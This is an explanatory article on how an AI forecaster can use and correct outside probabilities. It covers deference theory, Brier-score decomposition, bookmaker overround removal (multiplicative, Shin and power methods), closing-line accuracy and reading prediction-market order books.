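# External probability sources as anchors for AI forecasts: bookmaker odds, prediction markets, professional forecasts and expert surveys

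## What an outside probability can tell an AI, and how to score it

People publish probabilities for many future events, including football matches, elections, recessions and court rulings. An AI system asked to estimate the probability of such an event can often look up a published one. An anchor is an outside probability that an AI uses as a starting point for its own estimate or as a check on it. Most anchors come from bookmakers, prediction markets, professional forecasters or expert surveys. These sources differ in how people produce the probabilities, how accurate they have been, and what the people who produce them stand to lose if they are wrong.

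Suppose an AI was asked in November 2026 whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point at its meeting on 8 and 9 December. A bookmaker might offer odds on it. The bookmaker's staff set the odds, and if they set them badly, the firm pays out to the customers who noticed. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The traders determine the price, and those on the wrong side lose their stakes. An economist at a bank may publish a forecast, and a bad one harms the economist's reputation and perhaps drives away clients. A news agency or a university may survey many experts at once. Respondents lose little if they are wrong, and nothing if the survey leaves out names.

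For the Federal Reserve question, an AI could have found a survey and a market price that looked far apart. EconoTimes' *Reuters Poll Finds All 101 Economists Expect December Fed Rate Hike* (2026) reports that all 101 economists whom Reuters polled between 6 and 10 November expected the quarter-point rise. EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December* (2026) reports a price of 75% on the American exchange Kalshi on 8 November. The two need not conflict, because the economists named only the outcome they expected. If all 101 had thought a rise 75% likely, as the traders did, the poll would still have come out 101 to 0. An AI that entered the poll as a probability of 100% would have misread it.

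The 75% was the price of one target range, 4% to 4.25%, so the other 25% covered a larger rise as well as no rise. An AI asked about a rise of any size should have started a little higher than 75%.

### When the AI can take the number as it stands

Write A for the event, x for the probability that the source gives, and K for everything else the AI knows. The AI needs

P(A | the source gives x, and K).

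This equals x only if the source deserves full deference on the question. Philosophers have a name for a source of that sort. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from a local weather forecaster whom he trusts completely: if her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. Adapting a term from the logician Haim Gaifman, he calls such an advisor an expert. Formally, a person with probabilities P treats an advisor as an expert if

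P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

for every proposition H and every set of probabilities P′ that the advisor might have. An AI that looks up a price sees one number and not the whole of P′, so a weaker condition is closer to its situation. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls it local deference: one's probability for a proposition, given that the expert's probability for it is n, is n. Gaifman showed in 1988, with an artificial example of three possible worlds, that a person can defer number by number without deferring to the expert's probabilities as a whole. Gallow proves that the two come apart only in examples of that same circular shape, and concludes that the difference has no philosophical importance.

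An AI might defer to a source because the source has more information, or because it draws better conclusions from the information it has. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, called the first kind of source a database expert and the second an analyst expert. An eyewitness is a database expert for a court, and a psychiatrist who has read the same file as the judge is an analyst expert.

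The distinction matters as soon as the AI knows something that the source does not. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, while his forecaster, who knows nothing of it, puts rain at 5%. He should not adopt her 5%. If he still trusts her judgment, he should adopt the probability she would give if someone told her about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor whom one treats this way a guru, and the condition becomes

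P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the extra information. An AI that consulted the Kalshi price of 8 November two days later was in much the same position. On 10 November new inflation figures came out, and they met one of the conditions that a Federal Reserve governor, Christopher Waller, had cited for considering a larger increase. The AI would have wanted the price that the traders would set with those figures in front of them. A human forecaster can answer such a question. An old price cannot, and the AI has to work out the answer for itself.

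Log odds make that easier. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and its log odds are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. On this scale Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes an addition:

new log odds = old log odds + ln(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. For example, the Kalshi price had reached 95% by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026). The earlier price of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and log odds of 1.10; 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log odds of 2.94. So over those four weeks the price moved as though traders had received evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19/3, or about 6.3, in favour of a quarter-point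 rise.

Equal gaps in probability can also be very unequal in log odds. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log odds, while going from 97% to 99% adds 1.12, fourteen times as much. For this reason, statisticians often correct a source's probabilities on the log-odds scale. The simplest correction multiplies the log odds by a constant, called the recalibration slope. If a source's forecasts have been too close to 50%, the slope is above 1. A slope of 1.3 would turn 75% into about 81%.

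Full deference is rare. Elga would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had lost her mind. He adds that even a perfect advisor does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody is certain they can tell which advisors are good. Similarly, if an AI sees a price of 97% for something that all the day's news makes improbable, the most likely explanation is probably that the AI has misread the contract or opened the wrong page.

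Elga deliberately leaves open how far to trust a given advisor, since the answer will differ between dentists and mathematics professors. A source that publishes probabilities is easier to assess than a dentist because anyone can compare its probabilities with what happened.

### Measuring a source against events

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 50% therefore scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A source's score is the average over its questions, and lower is better.

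As Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, note, the score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting what she really believes. The algebra is short. If she believes the probability is p and reports f, she expects to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what she reports, and the term (f − p)² is zero only when f = p. Someone who believes 75% and reports 75% expects to score 0.1875. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50%.

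A single average score combines two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, it rains on 30% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination, which the statistics literature calls resolution, is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not.

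Calibration is close to the condition for deference, but it leaves out K. A source is calibrated if P(A | the source gives x) = x for someone who knows nothing except x. Elga's forecaster may be calibrated, so that it rains on exactly 5% of the days to which she gives 5%, but her number will still be badly off on a day when somebody seeds the clouds.

Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that in a sport without draws, a market could price every team at 50% and be perfectly calibrated, but its prices would give no information about who will win. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful.

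Statisticians separate the two virtues by sorting the forecasts into groups, one for each probability that the source used. Suppose there are N forecasts in all. Group k holds nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and a fraction oₖ of its events happened, while a fraction ō of all the events happened. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The terms, from left to right, are calibration error, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. Discrimination has a minus sign because it lowers the score. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions, and Decker treats it as an allowance for their difficulty.

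Several forecasters answer the same set of questions, half of which come out yes. Anna always says 50%. Ben says 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and the events happen at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated. Anna scores 0.25. When Ben says 80%, he scores 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 the fifth time, which averages 0.16, and his 20% forecasts also average 0.16. Clara sorts the questions as Ben does but is overconfident, saying 95% and 5% where the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. The fourth row shows Decker's bold market.

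| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben: 80% or 20%, calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Clara: 95% or 5%, overconfident | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Bold market: 100% or 0%, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Clara is nearly as good an anchor for an AI as Ben. Once the AI has seen enough of her record, it can read her 95% as 80% and get Ben's score of 0.16. This correction can't help with Anna, because her forecasts contain no information that distinguishes one question from another. An AI can correct poor calibration if it has a long enough record, but it needs evidence from another source to correct poor discrimination.

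### Why scores from different questions do not compare

Suppose Dora forecasts rare events, of which 5% happen, and says 5% every time. She scores 0.0475, less than a third of Ben's 0.16, though she has no more discrimination than Anna. Her questions were easier to score well on, so a published Brier score means little unless you know what the source was forecasting.

Subtracting the base-rate term helps, since it puts Dora at zero and Ben at −0.09, but sets of questions with the same base rate can still differ in difficulty. Half of all coin tosses land heads, and in a list of lopsided football matches with the teams in random order, the first-named team may also win half the time. Both sets have a base-rate uncertainty of 0.25, but almost anybody can beat that score on the football matches, while nobody can on the coin tosses in the long run. It is safer to compare sources on the same questions.

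Karger and colleagues built that rule into ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI models on 1,000 questions about future events. Every model has to answer every question, so none can improve its average by skipping the hard ones. If a model skips a question drawn from a prediction market or forecasting site, the organisers fill in the crowd's own forecast. They concede that this may look generous, but they did not want forecasters to gain an advantage just by copying the sites' prices. For skipped questions built from statistical series, they fill in 50%.

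Timing can distort a comparison just as badly. Crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as a question nears its end, as Karger and colleagues observe, because more news has come in. If the Federal Reserve raises its rate by a quarter point on 9 December, the Kalshi price of 8 November will score 0.0625 and the price of 4 December 0.0025, a twenty-fifth as much, even though nobody's skill has changed. Prices taken just before settlement, the official decision on how a contract came out, make a market look even better, because the event may already be over by then. An AI's estimate from 8 November should therefore be compared with the market price from the same day.

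### Three ways to use an anchor

An AI can start from an anchor, consider what evidence the source lacked, and adjust the number by as much as that evidence warrants, as in the cloud-seeding case. This takes little work and suits sources that are hard to beat, but any errors in the anchor carry over into the final estimate.

The AI can instead finish its own estimate before looking at the anchor, then use the anchor as a check. An AI that starts from the market's 75% and ends at 77% cannot count the market's price as independent support for its estimate. If the check shows a large gap, the AI should look for mundane explanations first. The contract may cover a narrower event, or the price may be a week old. The AI should not count the gap itself as evidence against the source. Elga argues that when two people regard each other as equally good judges, it would be absurd for one to conclude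 that they are the better judge simply by listing their disagreements and assuming that the other made most of the mistakes.

Developers can also use an anchor as a training target, rewarding a model for coming close to the market price. Karger and colleagues use a similar method for grading in ForecastBench. Until a market question settles, they score each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day. This is useful because prices are available today, while outcomes may be years away. A single outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. A perfect forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625 when the event happens, which is three times in four, and 0.5625 when it doesn't.

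A forecaster graded against a price gets the best score by copying it. Suppose the price is 75% and the true probability is 60%. A model that answers 60% has a squared error of 0.0225 when graded against the price. Graded against the outcome, its squared error would be lower by 0.0225, on average, than if it had copied the price. Training against prices can bring a model up to the level of the market, but it penalises the model wherever its forecast is more accurate than the price.

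## Bookmaker odds: how lines are set and turned into probabilities

Bookmakers publish odds, which an AI has to convert into probabilities. Decimal odds give the total return on a winning bet of 1, including the stake. A winning £1 bet at 4.20 returns £4.20, so a bettor breaks even if such bets win 23.8% of the time. This figure, one divided by the odds, is the raw probability. American bookmakers usually quote money lines. *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities* (Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar, 2016) gives an example with a line of −160 for the favourite and +145 for the underdog. A bettor stakes $160 on the favourite to win $100, or $100 on the underdog to win $145. The raw probabilities are 160/260, or 61.5%, for the favourite and 100/245, or 40.8%, for the underdog.

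Those probabilities add up to 102.4%. The extra 2.4 points are the overround, which reflects the bookmaker's margin, and an AI has to remove it before using the odds. An AI that can see the odds on only one outcome can't do this and should assume the raw probability is somewhat too high.

### From the opening line to the closing line

A bookmaker's line is its current price for an event. The firm's staff or statistical model sets the opening line, often days ahead. The firm typically accepts only small bets at first, so that a mistake costs little, and raises the limit as the event approaches. Skilled bettors who think the price is wrong bet against it, and a bookmaker willing to learn from them moves the line. The last price before the start is the closing line.

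At the 2020 Arnold Palmer Invitational, the bookmakers Pinnacle and Betcris took bets on whether Christiaan Bezuidenhout or Sam Burns would have the better third round, according to the golf statistics site Data Golf. With the margin removed, Pinnacle's opening odds implied a 60.5% chance for Bezuidenhout, and Betcris's implied 46.6%. By the close, Pinnacle's figure had fallen to 50.1% and Betcris's had risen to 49.2%. Pinnacle typically moved further than Betcris. In 1,401 such contests where their opening prices differed by at least 5%, Pinnacle's price moved on average 55% of the way towards Betcris's opening price, while Betcris's moved 16% of the way towards Pinnacle's. Pinnacle often opened first, so some of its movement may have come before Betcris had posted a price.

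Pinnacle is the best-known sharp bookmaker. Hegarty and Whelan explain in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (2023) that sharp bookmakers charge low margins, make their money on volume, and accept bets from professional syndicates, whose bets they use to shape their odds. Retail bookmakers, which the trade calls soft, spend on advertising and customer profiling. They restrict customers who keep winning and may ban them. They also charge higher margins. According to Data Golf, random bets on golf would have lost 3.3% of the money staked at Pinnacle and about 7% at the retail firms Bet365 and DraftKings.

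Retail lines also move much less. In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues collected odds at nine points in the last 24 hours before each of 2,132 football matches. Between one point and the next, the odds changed 77% of the time at SBOBet, an Asian bookmaker that accepts winners, and 12.4% of the time at the British firm Ladbrokes. The paper also cites an estimate by a British group of racing bettors, based on a 2016 survey, that bookmakers had closed about 20,000 accounts in six months. A retail price may therefore stay the same because there was no news, or because the bookmaker had turned away the people who would have bet on the news.

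Many retail prices are nonetheless good because retail bookmakers get them from sharp ones. Hegarty and Whelan report that sharp bookmakers sell forecasts to retail ones, and Data Golf found that two of the smaller firms in its database mostly copied Pinnacle. When five bookmakers agree, an AI may therefore be seeing only one independent estimate. It also shouldn't pick out the most generous odds on offer. Bookmakers sometimes post these as a loss leader to attract new customers, usually with a low limit on stakes, so they don't reflect the firm's view of the event.

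### Whether bookmakers shade their prices

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, argued that bookmakers can earn more than they would by balancing the bets. If they know which side the public overrates, they can offer slightly worse terms on that side and still attract plenty of bets. In the popular account, a bookmaker instead sets the line to draw equal money on both sides and collects a commission whoever wins.

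The argument concerns point spreads, the usual form of betting on American football. If the favourite's spread is 3 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the team wins by more than 3, which Americans call covering the spread. A bettor normally risks 110 to win 100. Write p for the probability that the favourite covers, f for the share of the money on the favourite, and v for the commission on losing bets, here 0.10. The bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

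(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

If either p or f is one half, this comes to v/2, or 5%. If instead 60% of the money is on the favourite and the bookmaker sets the spread so that the favourite covers only 48% of the time, the profit rises to 5.8%. The bookmaker cannot move the spread much further, because a bettor who wins more than 52.4% of bets makes money, and anyone who noticed could back the underdog every time.

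Levitt's data, described in the working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), came from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 season of the National Football League (NFL). The 285 entrants made 19,770 picks against the spread. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side. Visiting favourites attracted 68% of the picks in their games, and those picks won 47.8% of the time. Levitt estimated that the skewed spreads raised the bookmaker's gross profit across all games from 5.0% to 6.2% of the money bet. Over 21 seasons, visiting favourites covered the spread in only 46.7% of games, which also fits the theory.

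Later evidence strongly supports one half of this, that bookmakers do not balance their books. Paul and Weinbach (2011) used the dollar amounts bet at one sportsbook and found them skewed towards big favourites and visiting favourites. Koleman Strumpf's *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* found that every operation he studied carried substantial financial risk, although cheap hedges were available. Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* found from the betting volumes that DraftKings publishes that the firm had taken a position on almost every bet.

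An unbalanced book does not prove shading, because a bookmaker that posts an unshaded line will also have one if fans prefer one team. Shading requires that the popular side win less often than its price implies, and the evidence for that is thinner. Levitt's contest entrants competed for a prize for the most correct picks, which gave them a reason to choose teams that their rivals would avoid. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, presents evidence against an earlier finding that bookmakers favour better-supported teams. Whelan adds that DraftKings would be unlikely to publish its betting volumes if they helped customers beat it. The 21 seasons of NFL results are the best evidence for shading. They justify a correction of about three percentage points for visiting favourites against the spread, but an AI has no good reason to extend that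 correction to other sports.

### Removing the overround

Consider a contest with two possible outcomes, at decimal odds of 1.25 and 4.20. Write Oᵢ for the odds on outcome i, πᵢ = 1/Oᵢ for its raw probability, and S for the sum of the raw probabilities. Here they are 0.800 and 0.238, and S is 1.038. The simplest correction, the multiplicative method, divides each raw probability by the sum:

pᵢ = πᵢ/S.

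The method gives the favourite a probability of 0.771 and the other side 0.229. It assumes that a bettor's expected loss is the same share of the stake on either side, in this case 3.7%.

In most betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more, on average, than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Hegarty and Whelan measured it in 84,230 European football matches, using average closing odds for a home win, a draw and an away win. They sorted the 252,690 possible bets into ten groups by multiplicative probability. The least likely group had an average probability of 14% and returned an average of 83 cents per $1 bet. The most likely group averaged 63% and returned 98 cents. Given the average margin in the sample, these returns imply true winning rates of roughly 12% for the least likely group and 66% for the most likely.

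Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, trace the bias to disagreement among bettors. Suppose Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley in a match that cannot be drawn. Fair odds are then 1.25 on City and 5.00 on Burnley. A City fan who puts City's chance at 90% will accept odds as low as 1.11, and so an expected loss of up to 11%. A Burnley fan who is over-optimistic by the same 10 percentage points, and puts Burnley's chance at 30%, will accept odds as low as 3.33, and so an expected loss of up to a third. A bookmaker that sets prices to maximise profit therefore charges the Burnley fan more. Levitt's bookmaker follows the same commercial logic, but in that case the popular favourite is the overpriced side.

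Two other methods take more of the margin from the longshot. The power method raises every raw probability to the same power,

pᵢ = πᵢᵏ,

and picks the k that makes the results add up to 1. In the example k is about 1.076, and the favourite comes out at 0.787.

The economist Hyun Song Shin derived a different correction from a model of a bookmaker facing insiders. As Whelan sets out in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2024), a fraction z of the money in the model comes from people who already know the winner. The other bettors divide themselves among the outcomes in proportion to the true probabilities. A bookmaker who expects to break even then sets odds such that

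πᵢ²/S = z pᵢ + (1 − z)pᵢ².

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)πᵢ²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)],

and z takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two outcomes there is a shortcut. The favourite's own odds put it at 0.800, while the underdog's odds put the underdog at 0.238 and so the favourite at 0.762. Berkowitz and colleagues show that the average of the two, 0.781, is exactly Shin's answer. It amounts to subtracting half the overround from each raw probability.

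Whelan shows that Shin's calculation yields a positive z even when there are no insiders, because the formula assumes that bookmakers make no profit, and real ones do. For an evenly matched contest without insiders, z equals the overround. The z of 0.039 in the example therefore does not mean that insiders placed 3.9% of the money. Shin's method can still be a good correction, but that has to be judged by how accurate its probabilities have been.

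The next table adds a more lopsided contest, at odds of 1.05 and 12.00, with nearly the same overround.

| Method | Odds 1.25 | Odds 4.20 | Odds 1.05 | Odds 12.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.800 | 0.238 | 0.952 | 0.083 |
| Multiplicative | 0.771 | 0.229 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Shin | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| Power | 0.787 | 0.213 | 0.945 | 0.055 |

The methods' probabilities for the favourite at 1.05 differ by less than 3% in relative terms, but for the longshot at 12.00 the multiplicative method gives a probability 45% higher than the power method does. The choice of method therefore matters more when an AI estimates the probability of an upset than when it estimates how likely a moderate favourite is to win.

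### Which method fits the results

*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, using odds from five bookmakers. It scored each method by log loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to the actual result), where lower is better. The multiplicative method had the highest log loss at all five bookmakers. Of the established methods, power had the lowest at four bookmakers and practically tied with Shin at the fifth, Pinnacle.

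Goto and colleagues also propose a method that subtracts from each raw probability an amount proportional to √(1 − πᵢ). It did best at three bookmakers, but the power method did better at Bet365 and William Hill. For odds of 1.25 and 4.20 it gives the favourite 0.787, which matches the power method to three decimal places, so an AI loses little by using the simpler formula.

Even at Interwetten, where the methods' scores differed most, the best and worst were only 0.0013 apart, on scores of about 1.005. Most football results have probabilities at which all the methods roughly agree. The gap was smallest at Pinnacle, as expected, because its odds contain little margin to remove. For ordinary questions, finding a low-margin bookmaker probably matters more than the choice of formula.

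When past results are available, an AI can estimate the correction from them. Goto and colleagues raised the raw probabilities to a power β, rescaled them to add up to 1, and chose the β that best fitted the results. With two outcomes, β equals the recalibration slope to apply to the multiplicative probability. The fitted β was above 1 at every bookmaker, from 1.06 at Pinnacle to 1.15 at Interwetten. A slope of 1.06 would move the favourite in the example from 0.771 to 0.783, between the Shin and power figures.

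Draws are an exception, because every method that corrects for the favourite-longshot bias tended to predict too few of them. The number predicted by the multiplicative method did not differ significantly from the actual number at any of the five bookmakers. Hegarty and Whelan likewise found that bets on draws paid slightly better than other bets of similar probability. This is probably because draws usually have longshot odds but are less affected by the bias. The multiplicative method is therefore the safer choice for questions about draws.

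### Asian handicaps

The bias might come from football itself or from the way retail bookmakers sell bets on it. Hegarty and Whelan could separate these explanations because bookmakers also price the same matches with Asian handicaps, which deduct goals from the stronger team. If Manchester City start with a two-goal handicap against Everton, a bet on Everton wins even if Everton lose by one. If City win by exactly two, the bookmaker refunds all bets. Sharp bookmakers take most of their football bets in this form, and retail firms largely follow their prices.

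With a whole-goal handicap there are three possible results, including the refund, but only two odds, so the odds alone do not determine the probabilities. Hegarty and Whelan filled the gap with r, the past frequency of refunds for that type of handicap. If the odds are O_S on the stronger team and O_W on the weaker one, then

P(the stronger team beats the handicap) = (1 − r) × O_W/(O_S + O_W).

For example, if the odds are 1.90 and 2.00 and a quarter of matches end in refunds, the stronger team has a 38.5% chance of beating the handicap. The past frequency of refunds was enough, because the odds did not further help predict which matches would have them.

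The resulting probabilities showed no favourite-longshot bias. In the traditional market, bets with a 26% chance of winning lost 9.4% on average and those with a 48% chance lost 6.1%. In the handicap market, the losses were 3.5% and 4.1%. The matches were the same, so the bias must come from how bookmakers and their customers trade in the traditional market. Whelan and Hegarty point to competition, because handicap bettors are very sensitive to price and would leave a bookmaker that overcharged them for longshots.

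For an AI, the most useful handicap is half a goal. The stronger team beats it only by winning the match, and a refund is impossible, so the AI can calculate the probability of a win from the two odds with one division. However, the evidence that handicap odds are accurate covers a limited range of probabilities. The sample used the handicap nearest to an even contest, and the average probability of a full payout ran only from 26% in the lowest tenth of bets to 53% in the highest, so it cannot show whether sharp bookmakers price a 3% outcome correctly.

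### Whether the closing line is the best estimate

If lines move because of news, the closing line should be the most accurate. If they move because bettors get excited about a team, the game's result will tend to undo the movement, as the economist Tobias Moskowitz said in an interview with the Becker Friedman Institute.

Data Golf compared bookmakers using a database of 106,204 bets on which of two or three golfers would do better. Calibration alone was not enough to tell the bookmakers apart. For example, when DraftKings gave golfers a 30% to 35% chance of winning, its probabilities averaged 32.6% and the golfers won 32.5% of the time. Pinnacle's closing odds were about as well calibrated. So Data Golf treated each firm's closing probabilities as the truth and used them to pick bets at the other firms. On bets where Pinnacle's probabilities implied a profit of more than 2%, the average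 expected return was 4.5% and the actual return was 3.7%. On bets chosen the same way using DraftKings' probabilities, the expected return was 5.6%, but the actual result was a loss of 4.1%. Data Golf concluded that the best forecast from all the closing odds would put 95% to 100% of the weight on Pinnacle.

Pinnacle's opening odds performed much worse. Bets chosen by comparing them with other firms' opening odds were predicted to return 3.4% but lost 1.1%, while random bets would have lost about 5.5%. Pinnacle's opening odds deserved about half the weight, and the other firms' prices contained information that Pinnacle's closing line later reflected. Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* also found that opening prices did not give the best estimates under any method of removing the margin. Data Golf's author bets on golf with his own model, so he has a stake in the comparison,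 but he concedes that most bookmakers predicted these contests at least as well as his model.

The clearest exceptions come from baseball. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* (Simon, 2024) followed the lines at four bookmakers from opening to closing for 3,681 Major League games. The forecasts were mostly reliable, but for weekend day games they were significantly worse at the start of play than 90 minutes earlier. Lines that moved in one direction also tended to move back, as happens when bettors overreact. Bouchard (2019) studied more than 88,000 games from 1977 to 2018 and found that lines that had moved further were less accurate on average. He also attributes this to overreaction, though big moves may be more common in games that are hard to forecast.

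The choice of bookmaker also matters. In *Line Movements and Market Timing in the Baseball Gambling Market*, Paul and Weinbach (2008) found that bettors at a Las Vegas firm in 2003 could have profited by betting against a favourite after the line first moved towards it. An offshore firm's prices in 2006 appeared efficient.

These studies support using a sharp bookmaker's closing line as the default, with some doubt about large late moves in baseball. But an AI often has to answer days before the event, when there is no closing line yet. It then has to use the latest line it can find, which is less accurate than a closing line.

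### Where bookmakers take less care

Within sport, the quality of odds varies with the money at stake. Whelan found lower bookmaker margins on higher-profile football and tennis events. An AI that looks up odds for a minor league match therefore has more overround to remove, and its choice of removal method matters more.

Odds on side bets can be even less accurate. Data Golf tested its model on bets where it estimated an advantage of at least 8%. The model returned 0.1% on contests between two golfers over a whole tournament, 1.7% on two-golfer contests over a single round, and 9.7% on bets about which of three golfers would have the best round. Pinnacle did not offer the three-golfer bets, so retail bookmakers had no sharp price to copy.

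There is much less evidence on bookmaker odds outside sport. The methods for removing the margin and the case for closing lines are both based on results from thousands of similar contests that ended within days. Bookmakers also offer odds on elections, but elections are too few and too different from one another for a test on that scale.

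## Prediction market prices: when 70 cents does not mean 70%

Prediction markets cover several subjects on which bookmakers have little record, including inflation, interest rates and the weather. Their contracts are usually binary. A Yes contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't happen. Someone who buys Yes at 70 cents stakes 70 cents to win 30, and breaks even if such events happen 70% of the time. An AI can therefore use this implied probability of 70% as a reasonable first guess, but for some contracts it is wrong by ten percentage points or more.

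### Reading a price off the order book

On Kalshi, customers trade with each other rather than with a bookmaker. One trader, the maker, posts an offer, for example to buy Yes at 28 cents. Another trader, the taker, can accept the offer and buy No. No then costs 72 cents, because the two traders together must put up the $1 that one of them will collect (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026, *Makers and Takers*). The order book is the list of offers not yet accepted.

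Their example is a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the cheapest Yes on offer cost 32 cents and the cheapest No cost 72 cents. Offering No at 72 cents is equivalent to bidding 28 cents for Yes, so the best bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best offer was 32 cents. The last trade had been at 28 cents, and Kalshi displayed 28%.

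The midpoint of the spread, 30%, was the better estimate. If the next taker had bought Yes, the displayed figure would have jumped from 28% to 32% without any news. The midpoint doesn't depend on which side the last taker took, and it can't be left over from a trade made hours ago.

A midpoint means little if the spread is wide. If the best bid is 10 cents and the best offer is 40, an AI should treat the market as giving a range. The amounts on offer matter too. In the inflation contract, only $33.60 of Yes was available at 32 cents and $16.80 of No at 72 cents, so one small order could have moved the midpoint. But another $3,336 of Yes was available at 33 cents, so a larger purchase would not have pushed the price much higher.

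### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that a market price need not equal the traders' average opinion, though people often describe it that way. In his model, which Bürgi and colleagues summarise, traders put all their wealth into whichever contract they think is underpriced. When Yes costs 70 cents, a dollar buys 1/0.70 Yes contracts or 1/0.30 No contracts. Each Yes contract is matched with a No contract, so 70% of the money must be on Yes.

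The price then shows only that the traders with 70% of the money think the event is more than 70% likely. If those traders all put the probability just above 70% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average belief is 49%. If those traders are all certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability just below 70%, the average is 91%. For a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

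Few people stake everything they own on one contract. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied with a model of more cautious traders, who choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q then buys

w(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

A negative number of Yes contracts means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No balance when the price p equals the wealth-weighted average belief. If richer traders hold the same views on average as poorer ones, the price is the average belief. This result depends on logarithmic utility. A 2017 paper by He and Treich showed that it fails for the other members of the family of utility functions economists normally use. Manski's range is nevertheless better read as a worst case than as a margin of error.

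An AI needs to know how often events at a given price happen, which is not the same as what the average trader believes. Fees and delays can make the price differ from that frequency even when every trader knows the true probability.

During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × p(1 − p) dollars per contract, or about 1.5 cents at a price of 70 cents. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a market in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. In this model, fees on winnings break that equality, but trading fees that cost both sides the same amount preserve it. Kalshi's fee is of the second type, because the formula gives the same fee for Yes at 70 cents and No at 30 cents. It can still leave small pricing errors uncorrected, since a taker who knows that the true probability is 71% would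 lose money on average by buying at 70 cents.

The delay matters because traders' money is locked up until settlement. Suppose an event is certain to happen in a year and Yes costs 97 cents, so a buyer would earn 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest, nobody has a reason to push the price higher, and No may keep trading at 3 cents although it is worthless. Page and Clemen found in 2013 that prices on the former exchange InTrade showed the same favourite-longshot bias as bookmakers' odds when settlement was far off, but no significant error close to settlement. They also explained how such delays could cause the bias.

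### Real money, play money and no trading

Kalshi and its largest rival, Polymarket, both use real money. Kalshi is a regulated exchange with named accounts, while Polymarket records trades on a blockchain under pseudonyms. Manifold uses play money, so its traders give up no interest by waiting, but they also lose nothing of value by being wrong. The lack of real stakes may matter less than it seems. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, writes that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that markets need them. He has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he is not neutral.

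Metaculus is often listed with prediction markets, but it is not a market. Its users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into one forecast, as *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Manski's problem of inferring beliefs from prices therefore does not arise, and there is no spread, fee or locked-up stake to correct for.

### How closely the numbers match outcomes

The broadest test, published by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues in *PNAS* in 2026, covers all four platforms. It uses about a million forecasts on twelve subjects, made from hours to years ahead. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, according to the abstract as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that they were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that they became more accurate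 after that mainly because their discrimination improved.

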